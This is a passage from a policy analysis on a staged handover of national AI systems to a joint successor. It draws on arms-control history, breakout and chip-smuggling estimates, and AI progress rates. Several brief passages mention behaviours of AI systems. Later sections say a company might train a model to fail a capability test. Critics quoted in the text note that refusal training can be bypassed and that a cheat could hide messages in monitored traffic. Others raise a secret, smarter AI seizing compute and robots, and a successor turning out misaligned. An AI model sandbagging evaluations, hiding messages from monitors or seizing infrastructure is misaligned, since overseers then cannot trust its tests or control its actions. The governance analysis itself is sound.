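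Sanctions need many governments to enforce them, so a government that rejects the trigger can weaken the response. A hold in a handover is easier, because each country only has to keep back its next batch of chips. Holds therefore suit automatic triggers better than sanctions do.

The expiry date also mattered, because the Europeans had to use snapback by October 2025 or lose the right to do so. A tripwire in a handover should last as long as either country has something to lose.

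### Suspensions that never ended

General treaty law already lets a country respond to a partner's serious violation. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty that the convention doesn't allow, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If one country commits a material breach of a two-country treaty, the other may suspend or terminate the treaty, in whole or in part. In a larger treaty, the other members can do so if they all agree. A member specially affected by the breach can also suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.

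A country should normally give three months' notice, unless the matter is especially urgent. The convention has no body that can quickly decide whether a breach has happened, so governments tend to judge their own cases.

Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in December 2007, long after the required reductions had ended. The treaty let a member withdraw with 150 days' notice but had no provision for suspension. Moscow complained that NATO countries had not ratified a 1999 update to the treaty and that the alliance had expanded. NATO countries replied that Russia had not kept its promises to withdraw troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped exchanging data and receiving inspectors, and in November 2023 it withdrew from the treaty.

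The New START treaty of 2010, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, broke down in the same way. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them restart. The United States declared Russia in violation in January 2023. A month later President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, alleging American violations, though Russia promised to stay within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then withheld some of its own data in response. The two countries had already used the only extension allowed, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

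Neither suspension had a fixed end or an agreed test for resuming, and each lasted as long as Russia remained in the treaty. Russia also stopped the inspections while promising to keep to the New START limits, so the Americans lost their best means of checking the promise. A handover needs a pause that stops the transfers but keeps the inspectors in place. Expelling them during a pause could itself count as a breach.

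These cases suggest that who decides should depend on the size of the response. Either country could impose a 60-day hold without giving proof, but only a panel with neutral members could extend it, and stepping back would require a finding that someone had broken the rules. To discourage nuisance holds, each country might get three for the whole handover, not counting any that the panel later judged reasonable. Both sides would put heavy pressure on the panel's neutral members, but a mistaken 60-day hold would do little harm, so the members would rarely have to decide in a hurry.

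### Ending the agreement

A treaty also needs rules for ending altogether. Finke examined how a cap on AI training might end, starting with earlier agreements on weapons and the environment. He found none with a test for when the treaty had served its purpose. These agreements deal mainly with members that want to leave early.

Finke used four criteria to grade seven possible conditions for relaxing or ending the cap. He ranks accuracy as the most important, meaning how well a condition shows that the danger has passed. Next are sovereignty, which is how much freedom the condition leaves each country, and verifiability, which is how clearly the parties can tell whether it has been met. Last is precedent, the condition's record in earlier treaties.

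| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for ending | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
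| Conditions that a later body sets | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness means better alignment research, stronger protection against misuse, and plans for shocks such as mass unemployment. It is the only condition graded high for accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. A record without incidents is easier to check. But someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident, and a quiet period under the cap may be weak evidence of what would happen without it.

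The global project is the closest match to a joint successor. Finke warns that if lifting the cap requires a particular country to join the project, that country can keep the cap in force by staying out. Likewise, any party could stall a handover by refusing consent to a step that needs everyone's agreement.

If countries can withdraw after extraordinary events, their grounds for leaving are hard to verify because each country decides for itself what counts as extraordinary. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise the withdrawal.

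Finke recommends a cap that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or end it.

When a training cap ends, both countries go back to training larger models, but ending a handover five years in might leave one country with a working national system and the other without one. The safer default for a handover would be to hold at a balanced stage, with the successor still running.

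Finke would let a country withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He wants a member to be free to resume larger training runs before an outsider catches up, assuming the outsider has bought enough chips to train a model at the cap and is starting to build the data centre. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but one developer has already finished a frontier facility in about four, so he chose four. Only 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

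The 12 months' notice in MIRI's draft treaty could keep a member bound for eight months after such an outsider had finished building. But a longer notice period also gives the partner that stays more time to prepare. In a handover, a country that has deleted its best model might need more than four months to train another. The treaty could reduce this danger by requiring that country's escrowed weights to be released on the day its partner gives notice.

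## How quickly could a party rebuild what it gave up?

A notice period of four or twelve months protects the remaining partner only if it can restore its own AI in that time. But a country that can restore its AI quickly can also cheat quickly, so negotiators would need to know how long rebuilding takes.

How quickly a party could rebuild depends mostly on what it kept. Breakout is a fast return to a forbidden capability using what the party kept or hid, such as a copy of its old weights and a hall of undeclared chips, and might take days. Reconstitution is rebuilding a capability the party really gave up, using its remaining knowledge, people and industry. It might take months if the party only has to train a new model, and many years if it has to build chip factories first.

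### Why hidden stocks matter more as levels fall

Nuclear strategists studied this problem when they asked what would happen if arsenals shrank towards zero. Suppose countries A and B agree to equal limits, and A secretly keeps two extra warheads as the limits fall.

| Warheads each country declares | What A really has | A's advantage over B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 102 | 2% |
| 20 | 22 | 10% |
| 10 | 12 | 20% |
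| 1 | 3 | Three to one |
| 0 | 2 | B has none |

Inspectors therefore have to do better as the cuts deepen. If B can tolerate a 10% disadvantage, inspectors can miss ten warheads when the limit is 100, but only one when it is ten, and none when it is one. In 1960 Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, drew a curve showing the need for inspection rising as arsenals fell. On this view, two countries that each keep a modest number of well-protected missiles need much less inspection than two that disarm completely.

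Thomas Schelling argued in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962) that countries would still be able to make weapons after abolishing them. A war between disarmed countries could become a race to rearm, so peace would depend on whether the country that started first could gain a decisive lead. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he imagined a world where "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis" and governments had standing plans to rebuild their bombs and strike their rivals' factories.

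The political scientist Charles Glaser argued in *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998) that a country with hundreds of protected warheads can ignore a little cheating because it could still retaliate, whereas a country with very few cannot. He also doubted that abolition would achieve much, since relations good enough to make it safe would already have made the weapons less dangerous.

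### Can the ability to rebuild deter?

In *The Abolition* (1984), the journalist Jonathan Schell answered the objection that states could rebuild nuclear weapons after giving them up. He argued that if everyone could rebuild, nobody would gain by starting, because the victim would soon have bombs too. He called this weaponless deterrence, in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation".

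Michael Mazarr, a security analyst, proposed a more cautious version in the 1990s that he called virtual nuclear arsenals. Countries would take their warheads apart and store the components separately under inspection, but would still be able to reassemble the warheads in days or weeks. In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008), George Perkovich and James Acton considered how far keeping the ability to rebuild could reassure former nuclear powers. They also noted that the same laboratories and staff could help a country cheat, and that countries that had never had the bomb might resent the privilege.

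Deterrence of this kind works only if the two countries can rebuild at about the same speed and neither can stop the other. If country A needs four weeks and country B needs twelve, A has the only bombs for eight weeks and can use that time to destroy B's factories.

In a handover, escrowed weights and sealed data centres would resemble Mazarr's stored components. A and B could each have the right to recover an old model and the same number of chips if the other cheated. Both would have to recover them at the same speed, which is easier to arrange with identical data centres than with two different weapons industries.

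### How the Iran deal measured breakout

Negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal estimated Iran's breakout time, meaning how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it dropped all restraint. American officials put this at two or three months before the deal and wanted to extend it to at least a year.

A centrifuge spins uranium to separate the useful form from the rest. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units of separation work, and one of Iran's basic centrifuges does a little under one unit a year. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of them, so enriching enough for a bomb would take just over a year. Iran also had to cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, because a large stock gives a party that cheats a long head start.

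The estimate left out the time needed to turn the uranium into a working bomb, and it could not account for a secret plant. It was also valid only while the limits were in place. After the American withdrawal, Iran installed better centrifuges and enriched more uranium. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, put the breakout time at about 12 days.

A year was supposed to give other governments enough time to notice a breakout, agree on a response and carry it out. With AI, too, a breakout would need to take longer than those three steps for governments to stop it. If inspectors count chips every three months, and governments need two months to agree on a response and one month to carry it out, a breakout that takes less than six months could succeed before the response is complete.

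### What a cheat would need

The weights are the easiest part to recover. The files can run to terabytes, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, but a country could easily make a hidden copy before the first inspection.

Inspectors can make later theft much slower. In Plan A, the connections out of the licensed data centres are so slow that smuggling the weights out over them would take decades, according to Astral Codex Ten. Guards also search people for USB drives. A one-terabyte file would take 20 years to send at about 13,000 bits a second, which is slower than an old telephone modem. A centre that answers many users at once needs to send out far more data, so inspectors would also have to check what leaves it.

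Chips are harder to hide, but recent smuggling suggests it can be done. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half the median.

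The smugglers had to evade American sellers and customs officers, but no inspectors were counting chips inside China. A treaty could improve on this by requiring inspections. However, a government could use its police and army to hide chips, and the first count would be difficult. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 large systems found in public data, though these make up only an estimated 10% to 20% of existing AI supercomputing power.

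A country could instead seize chips it has already transferred, if they are on its territory. This would take days, but its rival would see it happen.

A hidden site's power use could reveal it. The largest AI supercomputers have more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Half a million H100 chips would need about 700 megawatts with their cooling, though newer chips do the same work with less power. But 15,000 H100s would need only about 20 megawatts, which a government could draw from a steelworks' supply. A cheating party could also spread its chips over many small sites, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres.

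Secrecy would also depend on the staff. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably work well, and have worked before. The Soviet Union, however, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a secret germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections, and although Western governments suspected the programme, they got their first detailed inside account only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

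If the staff have dispersed, rebuilding can be slow even when the documents survive. American weapons engineers struggled in the 2000s to make Fogbank, a warhead material, because they had kept few records of how they made it in the 1980s and most of the experts had left. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that making nuclear weapons takes so much unwritten skill that a world that stopped might partly forget how. AI researchers also rely on unwritten skill, but many would keep using it on the joint successor.

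Finally, a party that cheats may need to train a new model. The table shows how long the final training run would take if each H100 ran at 40% of its top speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Size of the training run | With 15,000 hidden H100s | With 500,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-R1's | 8 days | 6 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 6 months | 6 days |
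| 10^27 FLOP | 5 years | 2 months |

These times are minimums because they exclude failed runs, the experiments that lead to a better model, and delays from spreading chips over distant sites. Even so, a country that hid 15,000 chips could train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 between two quarterly inspections, and it wouldn't need to train one if it had kept a good model.

### Rebuilding the chip industry

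Rebuilding takes longest if the parties have also dismantled their chip industries. A commenter on Plan A proposed that governments destroy the leading chip factories and the machines inside them, and guessed that it would take 10 to 20 years to recover and train frontier models again.

China's attempt to make its own advanced chipmaking machine gives some idea of the difficulty. Former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines, completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025 by copying the company's technology, according to OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. A separate commenter dated the Chinese effort from about 2019 and cited a government goal of producing working chips by 2028, which would make it about nine years' work with experienced engineers and strong state support.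 A country that had once made the machines itself might be faster if its engineers were still available.

A joint successor would also need replacement chips, so the parties couldn't destroy the whole chip industry. They would have to place inspectors in the factories, and a country that expelled the inspectors would already have the equipment it needed to rebuild.

### How long would a secret project take?

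The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed estimates of how far a secret AI project could get under a deal. Its figures use different bases, so they are easy to confuse.

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | The share of existing chips that inspectors could trace, which Astral Codex Ten also applies to China's chips alone |
| 0.1% to 1.4% | The share of the world's AI compute that China could divert if it began a year before the deal and left no unambiguous evidence (an 80% range) |
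| 1.5 million H100-equivalents | The median size of a secret Chinese stock, before allowing for the chance that someone finds it |
| 500,000 H100-equivalents | The secret stock in the scenario's branch where China cheats |
| 200 million H100-equivalents | The world's stock at the start of 2029 in the scenario, about half of it used for AI research |
| More than a decade | How long a hidden project would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage |

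The cheating branch therefore gives China about 0.25% of the world's compute, which is in the lower part of the project's range. The median would be 0.75%. If inspectors missed 1.5% of the world's chips, 3 million chips would be missing, six times as many as in the branch. The 0.25% and 1.5% figures are consistent only if the 1.5% refers to China's own chips and China has about a sixth of the world's total.

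One reader asked why the hidden project would need more than ten years when, in the scenario, an unrestricted race would reach superintelligence about a year after the pause begins. The deal also requires companies to publish their new methods, which a cheating party could copy. The project behind the scenario replied that compute is a key driver of progress, and the cheating party has far less of it.

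A simple calculation, much cruder than the project's model, shows how much depends on that answer. The cheat has 500,000 H100-equivalents, 200 times fewer than the 100 million for open AI research. If research speed rose in proportion to compute, a year's work would take the cheat 200 years. If it rose with the square root of compute, the work would take about 14 years, close to the project's estimate. If it rose with compute to the power of 0.3, the work would take about five years. Nobody has measured this relationship for frontier research, so the project's estimate of a decade is an informed guess.

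The project estimates about a 10% chance that a secret effort would reach AI better than top human experts by 2040 without anyone detecting it. It puts the chance that the deal itself will collapse or badly weaken by then at closer to 50%. It expects lie detectors and better monitoring to rule out secret efforts by the end of the 2030s, but such tools don't yet exist.

### A leap in algorithms

The project's critics worry most about a discovery that makes compute much less important. One commenter thought researchers would probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted restrictions on publishing AI research, similar to US limits on what experts may publish about military radar.

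The human brain suggests that such efficiency may be possible. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that about 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain, though his range was very wide. That is roughly the top speed of one H100. With an algorithm as efficient as the brain, even the 15,000 hidden chips in the earlier example could run thousands of human-level minds.

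The project replied that researchers have long tried to imitate the brain without finding such a method, and that sudden leaps that need little compute are rare. Another commenter claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. The past rarity of such leaps is reassuring, but it is limited evidence because AI systems may soon do much of the searching for new methods themselves.

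A cheat could benefit whether methods are published or kept secret. If companies publish their methods, as Plan A requires, a cheat gets them without having to develop them. One of the project's supporters pointed out that if the United States and China share methods only with each other, both governments would learn of an efficient algorithm and could secretly run it. Plan A tries to limit the problem by having AI improve mainly through more chips, which a cheat can't copy the way it can copy a published method. Builders of a joint successor could do the same.

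### The successor as a check on breakout

In a handover, the capability moves to the successor, which can then oppose a party that cheats, whereas total nuclear disarmament leaves nothing to oppose a cheat's hidden bombs. If A and B each have 100 units of compute, and B hands over everything while A hides two units, the successor ends up with 198 and A's hidden stock is about 1% as large.

One Plan A author similarly thought that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else would also have strong AI, but might gain an advantage if the rest of the world had shut its AI down. A critic replied that abundant chips and robots would also help a cheater, because a secret, smarter AI could take over part of the existing compute and robot industry. If chips and robots were scarce, the AI would have to build them, and others would probably notice.

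The successor can check a hidden model only if it is large enough and has taken over enough tasks. If it guards 90% of B's networks and B has retired the national system that guarded the rest, A's hidden model can attack the remaining 10%. B would be most exposed in the middle of the handover, when it has given up most of its own defences but the successor can't yet protect everything. Early on, B still has its national system, and by the end the successor should cover every important network.

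The successor must also be willing to act against one of its founders, and it could do so in several ways:

- It could refuse to help A with forbidden research.
- It could warn the other parties.
- It could repair B's networks during an attack.
- It could withdraw its services from A.
- It could attack A's hidden computers.

The first three need much less authority than the last two, and governments might accept them more readily. They could also provide most of the protection, since a breakout fails if B's networks stay secure and B learns of it in time to respond.

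Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for systems like those available in 2024, given a few years of well-funded research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. The successor's refusal would not stop A from running its own hidden model. A might also get the successor's help by disguising forbidden research as ordinary work. One critic of Plan A noted that users can often bypass an AI's training to refuse, and that a cheat could hide messages in monitored traffic.

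The location of the successor's chips matters as much as its instructions. Suppose half of its 198 units are in A and half in B, and A seizes its half. A then has 101 units, including the two it hid, and B has 99. This is the same 2% advantage that two hidden warheads give against 100, so A has gained little, provided that B can use its own half. If three-quarters of the chips are in A, seizing them gives A 150.5 units to B's 49.5, about three to one, and the successor's size now helps A.

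An even split of the chips also helps if the successor proves faulty or misaligned. Very slow rebuilding would protect both countries from each other but leave them with no alternative to a system they no longer trusted. If each country hosts half and can recover its old weights from escrow, both can return to national systems together. This requires storing the escrowed weights offline, where the successor cannot change them.

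## Can a negotiated schedule keep up with AI progress?

Storing a country's old weights as a fallback helps only if they are still useful when the country needs them. That depends on how fast other AI systems improve and how long governments take to move from one step to the next.

### How fast AI improves

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take, and defines the 50% horizon as the length at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would finish about half the software jobs that take an expert five hours.

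In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic estimated roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

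Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The estimates differ because they start in different years and use different tasks and success rates. Over three years the differences become very large.

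| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 5.6 | 48-fold |
| 131 days | 8.4 | 330-fold |
| 4.2 months | 8.6 | 380-fold |
| 4 months | 9 | 512-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1,000-fold |
| 89 days | 12.3 | 5,000-fold |

A separate index from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one capability score, gives a rough check. It has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version of the index gives 16.4 points a year, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points have corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that measure, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4.

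Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed score had halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months), a nearly threefold reduction each year. By comparison, even the fastest data centres take four months to a year to build, according to Finke's figures.

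These rates may be rising because companies now use AI to build AI. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused it. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

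### What the growth rates leave out

A 512-fold increase would take models from week-long tasks to tasks of about ten years. Nobody has a set of ten-year tasks to test this on. Even in January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

The tasks are also mostly software jobs that a computer can mark. The November update added work that needs judgment, such as designing new tests for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

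Work inside the companies is messier than the tests, and models do worse on it. Naam calculates that they reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while the test results would predict tasks more than 30 times as long. Progress on this work is still fast. Agents' success on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

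Equal multiples in AI time horizons may not be equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The recent pace of growth also may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly.

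Even the slowest rate in the table gives a 48-fold increase in three years, so the doubts matter less to a negotiator than they might seem to.

### How long treaties take

| Treaty | Negotiation | Ratification | Carrying out the cuts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty | 1 year 8 months | 1 year 8 months | 3 years 4 months | 6 years 8 months |
| New START | 11 months | 10 months | 7 years | 8 years 9 months |
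| INF Treaty | 6 years | 6 months | 3 years | 9 years 6 months |
| START I | 9 years 1 month | 3 years 4 months | 7 years | 19 years 5 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 years | 4 years 7 months | 26 years | 43 years |

These figures include interruptions, such as the Soviet walkout that stopped the INF and START talks for more than a year. The ratification period runs from the final text to the date the treaty took effect. For the CFE Treaty, it ends when members began applying the treaty provisionally.

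The CFE Treaty was quick by these standards, yet 40 months passed between the first meeting and the day its rules began to apply. In that time, AI task length would grow about a thousandfold if it doubled every four months, or about 74-fold if it doubled every 196 days.

Governments can move faster. In 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the treaty banning most nuclear tests in under two weeks, and it took effect about two months after they signed it. But they had been discussing a ban since 1958, and they avoided the need for inspections by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. A handover can't avoid inspections that way.

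### A limit that has to fall

Suppose two governments limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft treaty, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result by two-thirds each year. The governments would have to lower the limit every year to keep the most capable permitted model from improving.

| Years after the start | Limit that holds capability still | What a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves, in today's terms |
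|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^25 |

After three years the limit would be one twenty-seventh of its original level. The limit would have to fall only to about a sixth if the compute needed halved every 14 months, but to about 1/147 if the compute needed halved every five months. The governments wouldn't know the right figure until they had seen that year's methods.

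Enforcement gets harder as the limit falls. At the speed assumed in the previous section, the 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored sites would need about five years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, but only 67 days to complete one of 3.7 × 10^22. For the smaller run to take about five years too, the allowance would have to fall below a single chip.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that models trained at the limit will be more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. It therefore lets the parties change the thresholds, in addition to banning some research.

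An earlier freeze failed in a similar way. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop adding long-range missile launchers for five years. The agreement didn't limit warheads, so both countries put several on each missile and their arsenals kept growing.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, offers a better precedent. Its members can tighten the cuts to chemicals already on its list without ratifying a new treaty, and a change normally binds every member about six months after notice. The original schedule was to halve the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members decided to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996.

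The two governments could go further and have the limit on training fall by two-thirds each year unless both agree on a different figure. Neither could then keep the limit too high by refusing to negotiate.

### Dates go stale

Forecasts by well-informed people can go out of date in weeks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, guessed that the best models would have a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) judged her forecasts much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The working week reported in November is near the top of her January range, though METR had changed the set of tasks by then.

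If negotiators in January had used that forecast to schedule a safety review for December, the review would have come too late. They could instead have required a review as soon as any model reached a 12-hour horizon. Steps that respond to danger should therefore depend on measured capability.

It is difficult to choose a measure of AI progress for the schedule to follow. In 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published its own figures to encourage others to do the same. But perplexity covers only the first phase of training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A schedule tied to perplexity would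 have shown almost no progress in that time.

No single score avoids the problem completely. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an online essay, argues that no measure of AI has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, so a small rise in a score can hide a large rise in ability. Negotiators could instead choose particular abilities to test for, such as breaking into a well-defended hospital network without human help. Both governments would learn what they want to know, but a company might train its model to fail the test, so the testers would need access to the model itself and not just its answers.

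Finke suggests giving the judgment to a council of experts, who could either estimate the overall chance of catastrophe or rule on a list of specific research problems. Governments might reject an overall estimate because they weigh mass unemployment, accidents and military danger differently. A list is easier to apply but might leave out the danger that turns out to matter.

Dates are still useful for physical work. Moving 100,000 chips or installing cameras takes about the same time however capable the models are, and a country should be able to plan for it. A date can also set a deadline for a review if no model reaches the agreed level. But Finke warns that if companies expect a limit to expire on a known date, they can spend the months before it preparing for a burst of training.

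### Old models lose their value

Suppose A puts its hospital model in escrow while the best models elsewhere double their time horizon every four months. After a year the stored model can handle tasks only an eighth as long as the best models, and after three years 1/512 as long. A could get its model back if B cheated, but attackers might have much better models by then.

A could deposit an updated model every six months, but it would then have to keep training national models, which the handover is meant to end. It could instead keep a claim on chips held in escrow and train a new model with current methods after a breach. The 500,000 H100 chips in the previous section's example could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in six days, although preparing for it would take much longer.

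A and B could also each hold an escrowed copy of the latest successor. This would protect A if B seized the joint data centre, but not if the successor was faulty, since the copy would have the same fault. The old national model is still worth keeping for that case, even if it is weaker.

### The successor has to catch up

The national systems may improve while the two countries build their replacement. If the successor takes 18 months to design and train, and the national systems' time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that period. A successor designed to match the models in use at the start would be badly outdated by the time it was ready.

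Suppose the successor's time horizon is *G* times shorter than the national systems', and doubles every *s* months while theirs doubles every *n* months. The successor catches up after

log₂ *G* / (1/*s* − 1/*n*) months.

If the successor is eightfold behind and doubles every four months while national systems double every six, it needs 36 months to catch up. If the national systems stop improving, it needs 12. If both double every four months, it never catches up.

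The successor could improve faster by using both countries' chips and methods. However, it gets most of the chips only as the national systems shut down, and neither country wants to shut down its system until the successor is ready. Giving the successor newly made chips first, while existing chips keep running the national systems, is part of the solution.

### Freeze first, then hand over

Stopping the training of new national models would solve much of the problem. Escrowed weights would keep more of their value, and the successor could catch up with a fixed target. The governments could also negotiate the later steps without the military balance shifting every few months.

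A freeze can begin before there is a treaty. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the three countries did not sign a treaty until 1963. A freeze on AI would also give negotiators time, and it could break down in the same way.

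A freeze also preserves the existing gap between the two countries' models. If Chinese models are seven months behind, Beijing would be agreeing to stay behind until the successor was ready, so it might ask for early access to the successor in return. The freeze cannot cover the successor. Researchers from both countries would keep learning how to train better models at the joint site, and would take that knowledge home if the agreement failed.

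### Raising a shared ceiling

Plan A's shared ceiling on capability would preserve more of AI's economic benefits than a freeze would. In a handover, the governments could agree to raise the ceiling only after the successor had reached that ceiling on the tasks it was due to take over. A country that wanted better national models would then have a reason to help improve the successor.

The ceiling needs a safety margin because companies don't always know how capable a model will be before they train it. If the doubling rate is fast, a few extra weeks of training could push a model past the ceiling.

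Plan A would also make growth easier to predict, because it relies on more chips instead of new algorithms. Inspectors can see new data centres months before they open, so the governments could plan the next rise in the ceiling. But METR's work at Anthropic suggests that recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in compute. To follow Plan A, companies would have to hold back the improvements that currently help them most, and inspectors would have to look at training code to confirm that they were doing so. The Lightcone employee's alternative, limiting chips while algorithms improve, would be easier to check but would make capability harder to predict.

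### Using AI to speed up the process

AI could shorten some of the delays. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Inspectors could use similar agents to search chip logs and power records. But it is easier for a company to monitor its own training run than for inspectors to find one that a government is trying to hide.

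Negotiation requires the kind of judgment that models handled badly in METR's November tests. The country with the better model would also get better advice, so the other might refuse to use AI in the talks. Even if AI had halved the 20 months of CFE negotiations, the whole process would still have taken 30 months, enough time for 7.5 doublings at one every four months, or about 180-fold growth.

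Governments can also avoid ratification, as with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which the US Senate never approved as a treaty. Skipping ratification made the deal quicker to start but easier for the next president to abandon.

### Going too slowly

A longer handover has more time to fail. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A a 50% chance of collapsing or badly weakening by 2040. If that estimate covers ten years and the risk is the same every year, the chance of such a failure would be 29% for a five-year handover and 75% for a 20-year one. Other countries might also catch up during a long freeze. MIRI thinks the next closest countries could do so within a couple of years unless the agreement covers them too.

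Delay also carries risks outside the agreement. Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, so the longer governments wait for safer AI, the longer they face those dangers without its help. He thinks a delay of decades could be justified, but not one of centuries.

### Going too fast

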